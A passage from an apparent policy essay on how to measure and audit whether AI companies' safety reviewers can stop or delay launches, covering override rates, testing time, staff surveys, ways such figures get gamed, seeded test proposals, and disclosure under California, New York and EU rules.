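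OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Automated tests can now do in an afternoon what once took people weeks, and 40 testers working for five days put in as much time as ten working for 20. But some problems take time to appear, however many testers there are. For example, testers can't learn in five days whether users will become dependent on a chatbot after two months.

Which version the testers had also matters. A company might test an early version for three months, change it substantially and release the new version two days later. The most useful figure would be the number of days between the testers getting the final version and the decision to release it. This is easy to collect, since a company already knows both dates.

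An even better record would show which tests the safety staff planned and which they finished. If they completed every test in a week, the short testing period may not matter. If they dropped a third of the tests to meet a launch date, the company put the date ahead of the evidence. A company that sometimes delays launches when testing overruns is giving up something for safety, even if no reviewer ever has to object.

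### Employees who speak publicly

David Robinson led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an October 2026 essay for the Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports his argument and OpenAI's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. A week later, he told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

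Robinson is a useful witness because he saw the same process many times. A decision log could show that reviewers approved all 12 launches but not that the reviewers were tired and had no time to look further. He also gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies, so he is less likely to have exaggerated. But we can't use his complaint about the pace of work to count overruled objections, and colleagues who worked on the same launches may have thought they had enough time.

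The open letter from the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed is harder to interpret, because they and the company disagree about the reason. The accusations they respond to in the letter concern how they handled information, not their opinions about safety. Korbak and colleagues deny leaking details of a new type of model to the press. They say their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules on such contacts at the time. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had opened a sensitive email meant for an executive. She says this was an accident, that she reported it within minutes, and that she had earlier asked OpenAI to remove her access to the account.

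If OpenAI's accusations are true, the dismissals don't show that it punishes people for raising safety concerns. Colleagues may still have become more cautious, because safety researchers often need to talk to outsiders and can't be sure which conversations could get them fired. The dismissed employees also write in their letter that, until the week they were fired, staff could disagree openly and the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. This is evidence in OpenAI's favour, and people with a grievance had little reason to invent it.

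In November 2026, Axios reported wider unease, based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, staff feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to use safely. Some accused managers of caring more about winning the race than about safety. Others thought people could stay in control even if the models became much more capable. Anthropic's chief executive said after the stock market debut that the company would not speed up training until it was confident enough in its safety.

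The interviews show that these worries exist at both companies, but not how common they are. Reporters look for people with something to say, and they could easily find 20 worried people among thousands of contented ones.

Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, and some have spoken under their own names. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao compares a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. But the petition asks the industry to coordinate on slowing down, so someone could sign it while believing that their own employer treats its reviewers well. Signing was also probably not very risky, because OpenAI's chief executive has said that the industry may have to control its pace, and Fortune quotes Anthropic as saying that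 some of its senior leaders signed a letter on the subject.

### Employees who stay silent

Complaining about one's own employer is riskier. Kahn's sources in 2024 asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI, or both. At the time, departing staff had to sign an agreement that allowed the company to take back their shares if they criticised it. OpenAI's chief executive said he had not known about the clause, and that the company had never used it and was changing the paperwork. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent out of satisfaction or for fear of losing their shares.

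People who can easily find another job, or who have already left, are more likely to speak. Those whose visa is tied to their employer or who hold many shares have more to lose. The people who speak may therefore be unusually secure or angry.

Favourable evidence can go unreported too. A reviewer who persuades a product team to drop a dangerous feature usually has no reason to tell a journalist, and confidentiality rules may prevent it. Product managers who think reviewers block too much rarely publish essays about it. Outsiders can collect public testimony easily, but they can't calculate a rate from it because they don't know how many people had the same experience and said nothing.

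### Asking everyone

An anonymous survey reduces this problem because it also reaches people who would never contact a reporter. US hospitals use a standard questionnaire from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a government body, to ask staff whether they speak up about risks to patients and whether those in charge listen. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel surveyed workers at all five of the company's US refineries. It found large differences between the refineries, which a company-wide average would have hidden.

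An AI company could ask its reviewers, engineers and product managers whether, in the past year, they kept a safety concern to themselves because they expected it to be ignored or held against them. It could also ask whether a product launched in that time before they had finished the tests they thought necessary. Questions about specific events are better than asking whether the company "takes safety seriously", because people have very different standards for that.

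Survey results can be much less certain when many people don't reply. Suppose a company surveys 200 people and 120 reply, of whom 30 (25%) say they held back a concern. The true share of all 200 could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 80 held back a concern, to 55%, if all of them did. The company should publish the response rate so readers can work out this range.

Safety teams can also be so small that managers could guess who gave which answer. One solution is a method called randomised response. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the overall share can still be estimated:

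share of "yes" answers = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share

If 60 out of 100 people answer "yes", the true share is about 20%. The extra privacy widens the margin of error to about 19 percentage points, compared with 8 if everyone answered the question truthfully.

Surveys measure what people noticed and were willing to report, which isn't always what happened. In hospitals, managers tend to give more favourable answers than staff who treat patients, so an AI company should report the answers of reviewers and executives separately. Staff may also give less favourable answers after a scandal, even if conditions haven't changed. A survey costs more than reading a budget but much less than auditing every computing job. Most of the money would go to hiring an outside organisation that staff trust to keep their answers confidential.

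### The measures compared

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show | Cost to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue limit | The most that a company plans to lose through a team's safety work | How much harm the money prevents, or whether managers enforce the limit | Very low for the company, but outsiders usually need a leak or a legal demand |
| Calendar delay | That a company postponed a stage of work | How much later dangerous capabilities arrive, or what the company did with the time | Low if the company recorded the original date |
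| Estimated effect of a delay | Roughly how much time the delay buys | A precise figure, because the result depends on a disputed model | High |
| Share of computing power | How much of a scarce resource goes to safety work | Whether the work succeeds, or whether the company has labelled it fairly | High if an auditor checks it |
| Testing time | Whether testers had time to examine the final version | How good the tests were | Very low |
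| Public staff testimony | Pressures and habits that official records omit | How common they are | Very low for outsiders, but sometimes high for the person speaking |
| Anonymous staff survey | How many staff report holding back concerns or seeing rushed launches | Whether their concerns were justified, or what those who didn't reply think | Moderate |

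## How can the figures be gamed, and what makes gaming harder?

A company that expects outsiders to judge it by its override rate can raise the rate without making any product safer. The imaginary company described earlier had 13 overrides in 200 reviews, or 6.5%. Suppose its product teams had also proposed 20 features they never wanted, argued for them and been overruled. The company could then have reported 33 overrides in 220 reviews, or 15%, and customers would have received the same products.

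### When a measure becomes a target

The psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a statistic to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he hadn't committed. The police then appeared to have solved more crimes, but when a confession was false, the real burglar remained free.

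Goodhart's law, from economics, is closely related to Campbell's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about attempts to control inflation through the money supply, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure higher stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The 20 unwanted features would illustrate the weak form if they only wasted everyone's time, and the strong form if they kept reviewers too busy to notice a real danger in another product.

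*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal. The unwanted features belong to the adversarial type, in which people with different aims manipulate the measure. The causal type includes cases where the person in charge changes the number directly, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything.

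A measure can also mislead when everyone is honest. The company with the best score has usually been lucky as well as good, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional type. If ten companies had 20 disputes each, and reviewers had an even chance of winning each dispute, the best record would on average be about 13 wins, the same as the imaginary company's. In the extremal type, a relationship that holds for ordinary values no longer holds at very high ones. Winning 60% of disputes is probably a better sign than winning 30%, but winning 100% may mean that reviewers object only when they're sure they'll win.

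### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

A bonus for overrides could make reviews worse even if nobody cheated. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is about what happens when a worker has several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them well. It begins with the argument over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests don't measure.

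In their model, the worker chooses how much attention to give each task, and the employer pays a salary plus a bonus for measured results. The main version assumes that effort is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. If only one task earns a bonus, a worker who cares only about pay and effort will give that task all their attention, even if the bonus is small. On a fixed salary, the same worker has no reason to favour either task and can follow the employer's priorities. The best contract may therefore have no bonus, even when the employer can measure one task accurately.

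Suppose a safety reviewer spends 20 hours a week advising product teams on early designs and 20 hours on formal disputes. Every ten hours of either stops one dangerous feature. The company then offers $1,000 for each override, and the reviewer moves all 40 hours to disputes. Overrides double from two a week to four, but the reviewer still stops four dangerous features a week, and now stops all of them at a late stage, when changes usually cost more.

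Most safety reviewers presumably care about more than pay, so they would shift less of their time than the model predicts. But the model also applies to a chief executive whose bonus depends on the override rate and who may know or care less about early design work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. An AI company that wants product managers to cooperate with reviewers could stop paying them for meeting launch dates, and it wouldn't need to measure cooperation to do so. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and harder-to-measure tasks in another. A company could have some safety staff advise on designs and others handle formal reviews, although the reviewers would then know less about the products.

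### Five ways to improve the figures

**A team can inflate the success rate by proposing features that are meant to be cut.** For example, the team behind the bill-paying assistant could add a function that borrows money in the user's name without asking. Reviewers would object, the product manager would write a memo defending it, and the chief executive would remove it. Twenty of these decoys would raise the company's contested success rate from 13 out of 20 (65%) to 33 out of 40 (82.5%). Weighting cases by revenue wouldn't help much, because the team can invent the forecasts. If it claimed that each decoy would earn $5 million, the revenue-weighted success rate would rise from 10% to 28%.

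A company can inflate its override count by relabelling agreed fixes as overrides. The company's product teams accepted 12 material changes without a dispute. Under the rule suggested earlier, a one-line email of protest would be enough to make a change count as contested. If teams sent one for each of these changes before giving in, the company would have 25 overrides in 32 disputes.

Executives can raise the reviewers' recorded success rate by settling disputes before they are logged. An executive can ask reviewers to "talk it through" with the product team before they file an objection. If the executive makes clear in five of the seven overruled cases that the reviewers will lose, and the reviewers leave those objections out of the log, their recorded success rate rises to 87%. This is hard to distinguish from good practice, since early conversations are often the easiest way to fix a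 product.

**Splitting launches.** A company can raise its review count without launching more products by logging a single launch as three separate decisions. If it did this to the 120 reviews in which nobody requested a change, its total would grow to 440 and its override rate would fall to 3%. Overruled objections would also fall, from 3.5% of reviews to 1.6%. A company might want a lower override rate if investors saw overrides as a sign of reckless product teams or frequent delays. A company that wanted a high success rate could instead split the cases its reviewers won. Logging each of the 13 overrides as two would give 26 wins in 33 disputes, or 79%.

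**Pressing reviewers not to object.** A manager can tell reviewers to save their objections for the most important cases, move a persistent objector to another project, or mention "collaboration" in a performance review. Setting a target for the contested success rate can also discourage objections, even if no manager pressures anyone. If reviewers had dropped all seven of the objections they lost, their contested success rate would have been 100%.

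| What the company does | Override rate | Contested success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Records everything honestly | 13 ÷ 200 = 6.5% | 13 ÷ 20 = 65% |
| Adds 20 decoys | 33 ÷ 220 = 15% | 33 ÷ 40 = 82.5% |
| Relabels 12 agreed fixes | 25 ÷ 200 = 12.5% | 25 ÷ 32 = 78% |
| Settles five lost disputes before the log opens | 13 ÷ 200 = 6.5% | 13 ÷ 15 = 87% |
| Splits 120 routine reviews into three each | 13 ÷ 440 = 3% | 13 ÷ 20 = 65% |
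| Presses reviewers to drop all seven lost objections | 13 ÷ 200 = 6.5% | 13 ÷ 13 = 100% |

None of these changes would make a product safer. Most can be made without a false statement, so an auditor who checked only each entry's accuracy could approve the whole log.

### Ambulances outside the hospital

There is no good evidence yet on how AI companies would game an override rate, because they don't publish one. English hospitals and ambulance services offer a well-documented comparison. From 2001, the government gave each of them a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of target, a few of which mattered most. Managers of organisations that did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results up to 2004.

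The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. By March 2003, hospitals in England reported that almost nobody had waited more than a year for planned admission. In the three UK countries without star ratings, 10% of patients on waiting lists had waited that long in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

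Some of the improvement was real. The UK's National Audit Office found that every hospital trust had reduced the time patients spent in emergency departments, and that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. But when inspectors surveyed patients in 2004–05, only 77% said the department had dealt with them within four hours, while the official figure was 96%. Patients may misremember how long they were there, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of 19 percentage points.

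Several tricks that Bevan and Hood describe have close equivalents in a decision log. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, much as an executive can delay the start of a formal dispute. Hospitals also had to find emergency patients a bed within 12 hours, and some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. A company can similarly relabel an agreed fix as an override.

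Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that staff in a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. Services also had latitude in what they counted as an emergency. Some put fewer than 10% of their calls in the most urgent category, while others put more than 50% there.

The most serious harm came from neglecting work that the targets didn't cover. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect, since the hospital moved effort from patients who didn't count towards the target to those who did.

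Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the data. They call this the "audit hole". The cynical explanation they suggest is that the government wanted good figures as much as the managers did, so it had little reason to look closely. The executives of an AI company would have the same incentive if they both set the override target and checked the log.

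Even so, most of the bad data wasn't fraudulent. Auditors who made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

### A safety tool judged by its press coverage

A company can also adopt what looks like a safety measure but has almost no effect. Kentucky accused TikTok of this in an October 2024 lawsuit. State lawyers had tried to black out passages about TikTok's internal documents, but local radio reporters found that they could copy the hidden text, according to Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), in *States probed TikTok for years*.

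TikTok's screen-time tool prompts users under 18 to stop after 60 minutes a day, though they can easily dismiss the prompt. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that, according to the lawsuit, TikTok judged the tool by three measures, none of which was a fall in teenagers' screen time. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". In a test, average use fell by about 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The company had allegedly planned to reconsider the design if use fell by more than 10%, and an executive had approved the tool on condition that it barely affected TikTok's main business figures.

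TikTok's spokesman replied that the complaint quoted selectively and took outdated documents out of context. The public has mostly seen Kentucky's summaries of those documents, and Kentucky is trying to win a lawsuit. But Allyn and colleagues quote a TikTok project manager directly: "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) similarly said that TikTok's time-management tools did not seem effective because users could easily dismiss them. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false".

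If safety reviewers at an AI company had asked for a tool like this and the product team had resisted, a coder would probably log an override, because the tool changes what the product does and the reviewers got what they asked for. To guard against overrides that achieve little, reviewers should write down what they expect a change to achieve, such as 20 fewer minutes of use a day, and the company should log the measured result next to it.

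Which result a company chooses to measure also matters. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sealed document, first reported by Bloomberg, which indicates that TikTok kept a safety change from 10% of its US users to measure engagement. Leaving some users out is a standard way to learn whether a change works. But a test that measures only engagement can show how much engagement the company loses, not whether the change protects anyone.

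According to ABC News, the Kentucky documents also show that TikTok staff called the company's published content-moderation figures "largely misleading" because the figures covered the harmful videos that moderators caught but not the ones they missed. An override rate likewise leaves out every danger that reviewers fail to notice.

### Making the log harder to fake

Time-stamped proposals are the simplest defence against decoys. If the system records when each team filed its original plan and prevents later edits, an auditor can spot a feature added the day before the review. But a time stamp doesn't show whether the team intended to build the feature, and a team that plans ahead can add its decoys earlier.

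The company could make decoys harder to produce by counting a feature only if engineers had already worked on it or the finance department had included it in a forecast. Few teams would spend three months building something they wanted reviewers to reject. But this rule would also exclude sincere ideas that reviewers stop early, and stopping those may be some of their most useful work.

A company should publish **fixed classification rules** before the year begins and apply them to every case, so that it can't redefine a material change in December to improve the year's results. But people who know the rules can still game them. If a delay counts as material after seven days, a product team can agree to an eight-day delay that doesn't affect its plans.

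An auditor can look for this by plotting the lengths of all logged delays. Bevan and Hood show the pattern for ambulances. When response times are recorded accurately, the number of calls falls gradually, though irregularly, as response times get longer, but "corrected" times produce a spike at eight minutes. A cluster of delays just over a week would deserve a closer look, although a company that releases products every Tuesday would have one even without gaming.

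Bevan and Hood suggest keeping some details of an assessment uncertain until afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on. An AI company could announce that an auditor will examine one quarter of the year closely, then pick the quarter at random after the year ends. This discourages gaming throughout the year, but honest staff may find it harder to plan their work.

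Reporting overruled objections next to overrides makes several tricks less effective. In the table above, the company with 20 decoys and the company that relabels its agreed fixes both have high success rates, but each still has seven overruled objections. A reader who sees "33 won, 7 lost" this year and "13 won, 7 lost" last year can ask where the extra disputes came from. However, publishing the number of losses gives the company a stronger reason to keep objections out of the log.

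**Not tying pay to the override rate** removes the most direct reason to cheat. No reviewer, product manager or executive should get a bonus for a high or low rate. Some pressure would remain, because a published figure also affects a company's reputation. English health managers feared the publication of their star ratings as well as being fired. Busy staff may also neglect the log if nobody's pay depends on it, so the company could make keeping complete records a basic duty of the job.

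### Planting a flawed proposal

The most direct way to test a review is to submit a test proposal that it should stop. In these seeded cases, the proposal has a known flaw, and the tester checks whether reviewers notice it and whether the company acts on their advice.

GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009) describes how investigators tested three US ethics boards by sending them a fake study, backed by fictitious companies, counterfeit documents and an imaginary medical device. BioWorld reported that two boards rejected it outright, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. A congressman who had requested the test said that if anyone at Coast had checked the data cited in the proposal, they would have discovered that it didn't exist.

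Coast replied that it had seen a low-risk trial, had no reason to doubt the people who submitted it, and wasn't required by the rules to check their credentials. BioWorld reports that Coast changed its policy afterwards. The reply is partly an excuse, since the board's job was to assess the study, but it points to a weakness of seeded cases. A reviewer who judges risk well may still miss forged documents, especially when colleagues normally tell the truth. An AI company should therefore plant a flaw in honest-looking test results rather than a fraud. For example, the test data for the bill-paying assistant might show that strangers can trick it into sending money, while the summary leaves this out.

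Three cases are also too few to show how often boards fail. By the Wilson method used earlier, one failure in three is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 6% to 79%. Ten cases would be better but still not conclusive, because a team that missed a quarter of such flaws would have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

A fake proposal is better at testing whether reviewers spot a danger than whether they can stop a product. To test whether they can stop one, a product manager would have to argue convincingly for the proposal, and the chief executive would have to decide without knowing it was fake. Someone else would need to know it was fake and have the power to prevent the launch. Even then, a fake product can't easily recreate the pressure of a launch that customers and investors already expect.

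Seeded cases take up reviewers' time, and staff who discover one may feel that the company doesn't trust them. The company should leave these cases out of its published figures, because counting the fake proposals that reviewers stopped would raise the override rate just as decoys do.

### Looking for the objections that are missing

An outside checker could reclassify a random sample of logged cases without seeing the company's labels. This would catch crude relabelling, such as a case logged as an override even though the product team had thanked the reviewers for their suggestion. But a simple random sample of 40 of the company's 200 cases would include only about four of the 20 logged as disputes. It would be better to reclassify all 20, plus a random sample of the other 180 in case some of those were disputes too.

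Recoding works less well against a careful forgery, because a staged protest can look the same in writing as a sincere one. Bevan and Hood recommend adding face-to-face visits. They cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where a member of staff gave the inspectors a useful tip at nearly every inspection. An engineer who knew that nobody had intended to build a feature might tell a visitor, but probably wouldn't write it in the log.

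Recoding also can't reveal an objection that never reached the log. To find those, the checker has to start somewhere else, such as staff messages and meeting records, collect the objections there and see whether each one has an entry. The number needed depends on how many are missing. If a share *m* is missing, and the checker draws *n* objections at random, then:

chance of finding at least one omission = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

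If 10% of objections are missing from the log, each one the checker draws has a 90% chance of being in it. The chance that all 29 in a sample are in the log is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, so the checker will find at least one omission about 95% of the time.

| Share of objections missing from the log | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
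| 1% | 299 |

One omission shows that the log is incomplete, but one in 29 isn't a precise estimate of how much is missing. If the checker finds none in 29, the missing share is probably below about 10%. It could still be 5%, and the missing objections might be the most important ones.

The formula assumes that the checker draws from a large number of objections. In a smaller collection with the same share missing, the same number of draws is more likely to find an omission. If four of 40 objections were missing, 29 draws would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. A company with only a few dozen objections a year might as well have the checker compare all of them.

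Finding the objections is harder. If one message in 200 contains an objection, the checker would have to read about 5,800 messages to collect 29. Searching for words such as "unsafe" or "block" would be quicker but would miss a tester who wrote only that a model felt slightly off. The checker could also choose launches at random and read everything written about each one. But a manager who keeps one objection to a launch out of the log may keep out all the others, so 29 objections from three launches would be weaker evidence than 29 from 29 different launches.

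Reading staff messages also raises privacy and legal problems, which the company could reduce by searching only the channels used for product decisions. But employees would soon learn which channels those were, and anyone who wanted to hide a dispute could then have it by phone, where no sample of written records would include it.

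## Who could check and publish the figures?

Checking an override rate requires the product teams' original proposals, the reviewers' assessments and probably some staff messages. Companies guard these records closely and have some good reasons to. But if nobody outside the company can check a figure, readers mostly have to trust the company. One compromise is to show all the records to a few people who agree to keep them confidential, and publish only the totals.

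### Reasons to keep reviews secret

A log entry describes an unreleased product, including its launch date, expected earnings and flaws. A competitor could learn from it what the company plans to sell next, or avoid spending months on a feature that had already failed review. That is a strong reason not to publish individual entries, but a yearly total reveals almost nothing. A company with only a few launches could group its figures or publish them a year late, so that readers couldn't match a number to a product.

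Security is a better reason for secrecy. If a company admitted overruling its reviewers about protections against cyberattacks, attackers would know which product to target first. Even a count of overrides by type of risk could identify the product if the company had launched only one major model that quarter. But the danger mostly passes once the company fixes the flaw, so it justifies delaying publication more than withholding the figures permanently.

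Company lawyers will probably worry most about the overruled objections. Each one is written evidence that the company knew about a risk and went ahead, and anyone suing over a death or a theft would ask for it first. If lawyers told reviewers to write less down, the reviews could get worse. But courts can already order companies to hand over internal messages, even without a log. A log would at least include the company's reasons, which should help its defence if the objection was weak. Potential plaintiffs would still learn from a published total that there were overruled objections to look for. Legislators could reduce this risk by barring the totals as evidence while leaving the underlying documents available to courts.

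Publicity could also make advice less frank. Product managers, for example, might stop showing reviewers half-finished plans. GAO saw no sign of this at agencies that already disclosed the changes OIRA had suggested, and publishing only totals, without names, should do even less harm. Staff may also fear their managers more than the public. The researchers OpenAI dismissed blamed the company's messages for their former colleagues' silence.

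California already limits what AI companies can remove from the safety documents it makes them publish, and the same rule would suit review figures. The state's AI safety law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a company remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It doesn't list fear of lawsuits or the need for frank advice as reasons. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

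### Four possible recipients

| Recipient | What it could see | Reason to look closely | Reason to look away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | Everything, including names and unreleased products | Directors share the blame for a disaster | They also want the company to grow |
| Outside auditor | Everything, under a promise of confidentiality | A careless audit damages its reputation | The company pays it |
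| Regulator, in confidence | Whatever the law lets it demand | It earns nothing from a launch | It may be short of staff or under political pressure |
| The public | Totals and broad categories | People bear the risk of a bad launch | Most have no time to study the figures |

Directors usually learn about disputes from the executives who settled them. Some may prefer not to hear about an objection, because ignoring a warning looks worse in court than never having received one. Reviewers should therefore send the log to the board committee without passing it through the chief executive's office.

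An auditor can spend weeks on records that directors would only skim. But an auditor who reports too many missing objections may lose the contract, so it would help if the board committee hired the auditor for a fixed term of several years.

Even an honest auditor can't do much if the company sets itself a standard that is easy to meet. Brittney Gallagher makes this point in an article for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new document to comply with it instead of its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, the new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. Similarly, an auditor could confirm a 65%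 success rate even if it left out every objection reviewers made aloud.

Financial auditors have a partial solution. In the United States, a nonprofit board writes the accounting rules under the supervision of a federal regulator, so companies can't invent their own ways to calculate profit. Gallagher also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would decide what AI rules should achieve and license competing private bodies to work out the methods. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too quickly for officials to define the best standards. This is a reasonable objection to fixed rules for testing models, but it applies less to rules for counting decisions, because a two-week delay can be counted the same way when the next model comes out.

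A regulator could compare companies, which no company's board can do. California already has a suitable channel. Large developers send its Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, and the office must limit access to staff who need them. The office could receive the details of severe overruled objections in the same way and publish combined totals. With only a few large developers, though, readers could learn little about any one of them from the totals.

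Publication lets researchers, customers and journalists follow the figures from year to year, but it can put honest companies at a disadvantage. A company that recorded every lost dispute would get worse headlines than one that recorded none, so no company has much reason to publish first. A rule requiring every large developer to publish the same form on the same day would reduce this problem.

### What current rules ask for

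None of the main rules in California, New York or the European Union requires a company to report how many objections its reviewers raised or how many it overruled.

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies have to publish a safety framework that explains how they review risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model, and what internal governance they use to make sure this happens. With each new model, they also have to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to disclose what the reviewers recommended or who made the decision to deploy.

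A company has to publish this summary only when it deploys a model, so the summaries would leave out any launch that reviewers stopped. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Disputes over a chatbot's flattery or adult content would usually fall outside that definition.

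SB 53's whistleblowing rules could bring some overruled objections to the board. A company must give staff responsible for managing the most serious risks a way to report dangers internally and anonymously. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, though it can withhold a report from anyone accused in it. But a reviewer can use this process only to report a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and most overruled objections wouldn't qualify.

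The law might also discourage a company from publishing a dishonest override rate. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher thinks is too small to deter companies as large as OpenAI.

New York's law is very similar to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

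Lawmakers replaced much of the New York bill with text similar to California's but kept several of their own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law creates a state office that can make rules for AI developers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement containing all the information the office requires, and from 2028 the office's annual report may include anything it thinks relevant to the safety of their models. The office may therefore be the regulator best placed to request review results without waiting for a new law.

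The EU's rules come closer to covering decisions. Independent experts wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) for the European Commission. The chapter is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Under the chapter, companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but they have to set their criteria in advance and should release a model only when all its systemic risks meet them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

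Companies that follow the code also report to the EU's AI Office on why a model's risks are acceptable and how they decided to go ahead. But a company can describe how it reached a decision without listing the objections, and if reviewers stop a model, the company has no release to justify. OpenAI promises to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. An auditor could compare that document with what the group originally recommended.

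The agreements California and Delaware reached with OpenAI in 2025 deal more with who has power than with what the company discloses. The Delaware terms let the Safety and Security Committee halt a release, but the known terms don't require OpenAI to publish how often the committee does so. The two states' attorneys general could probably ask for that number confidentially, since they supervise the charity that controls OpenAI.

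### The missing risk tiers

*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had published a framework in May to comply with the law. It sets out three risk tiers for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and loss of human control over AI. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls that approach exploratory and defines no tiers for it. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing which tier any of them had reached.

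OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had published tests of the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It had said much the same about the two documents when it released the newer one (OpenAI, 2026). The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, a danger OpenAI had been warning about.

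The newer framework's wording supports both sides. OpenAI promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, which leaves it some discretion. But it says it reviews the tiers for every category before accepting a model's remaining risk. If it did this for loss of control, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment involved. OpenAI could answer that it had published part of such a summary under another name, because the older framework covers AI that speeds up AI research and the newer one counts self-improvement as a loss-of-control risk.

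Only California's Attorney General can sue under this part of the law. Gallagher describes a February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in which OpenAI called the wording of its Preparedness Framework ambiguous. She points out that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model's release.

The Midas Project could make its accusation without leaked documents because OpenAI had named the categories in advance. If companies reported review figures on a standard form, anyone could likewise see whether a company had left a line blank.

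### Auditors by 31 December

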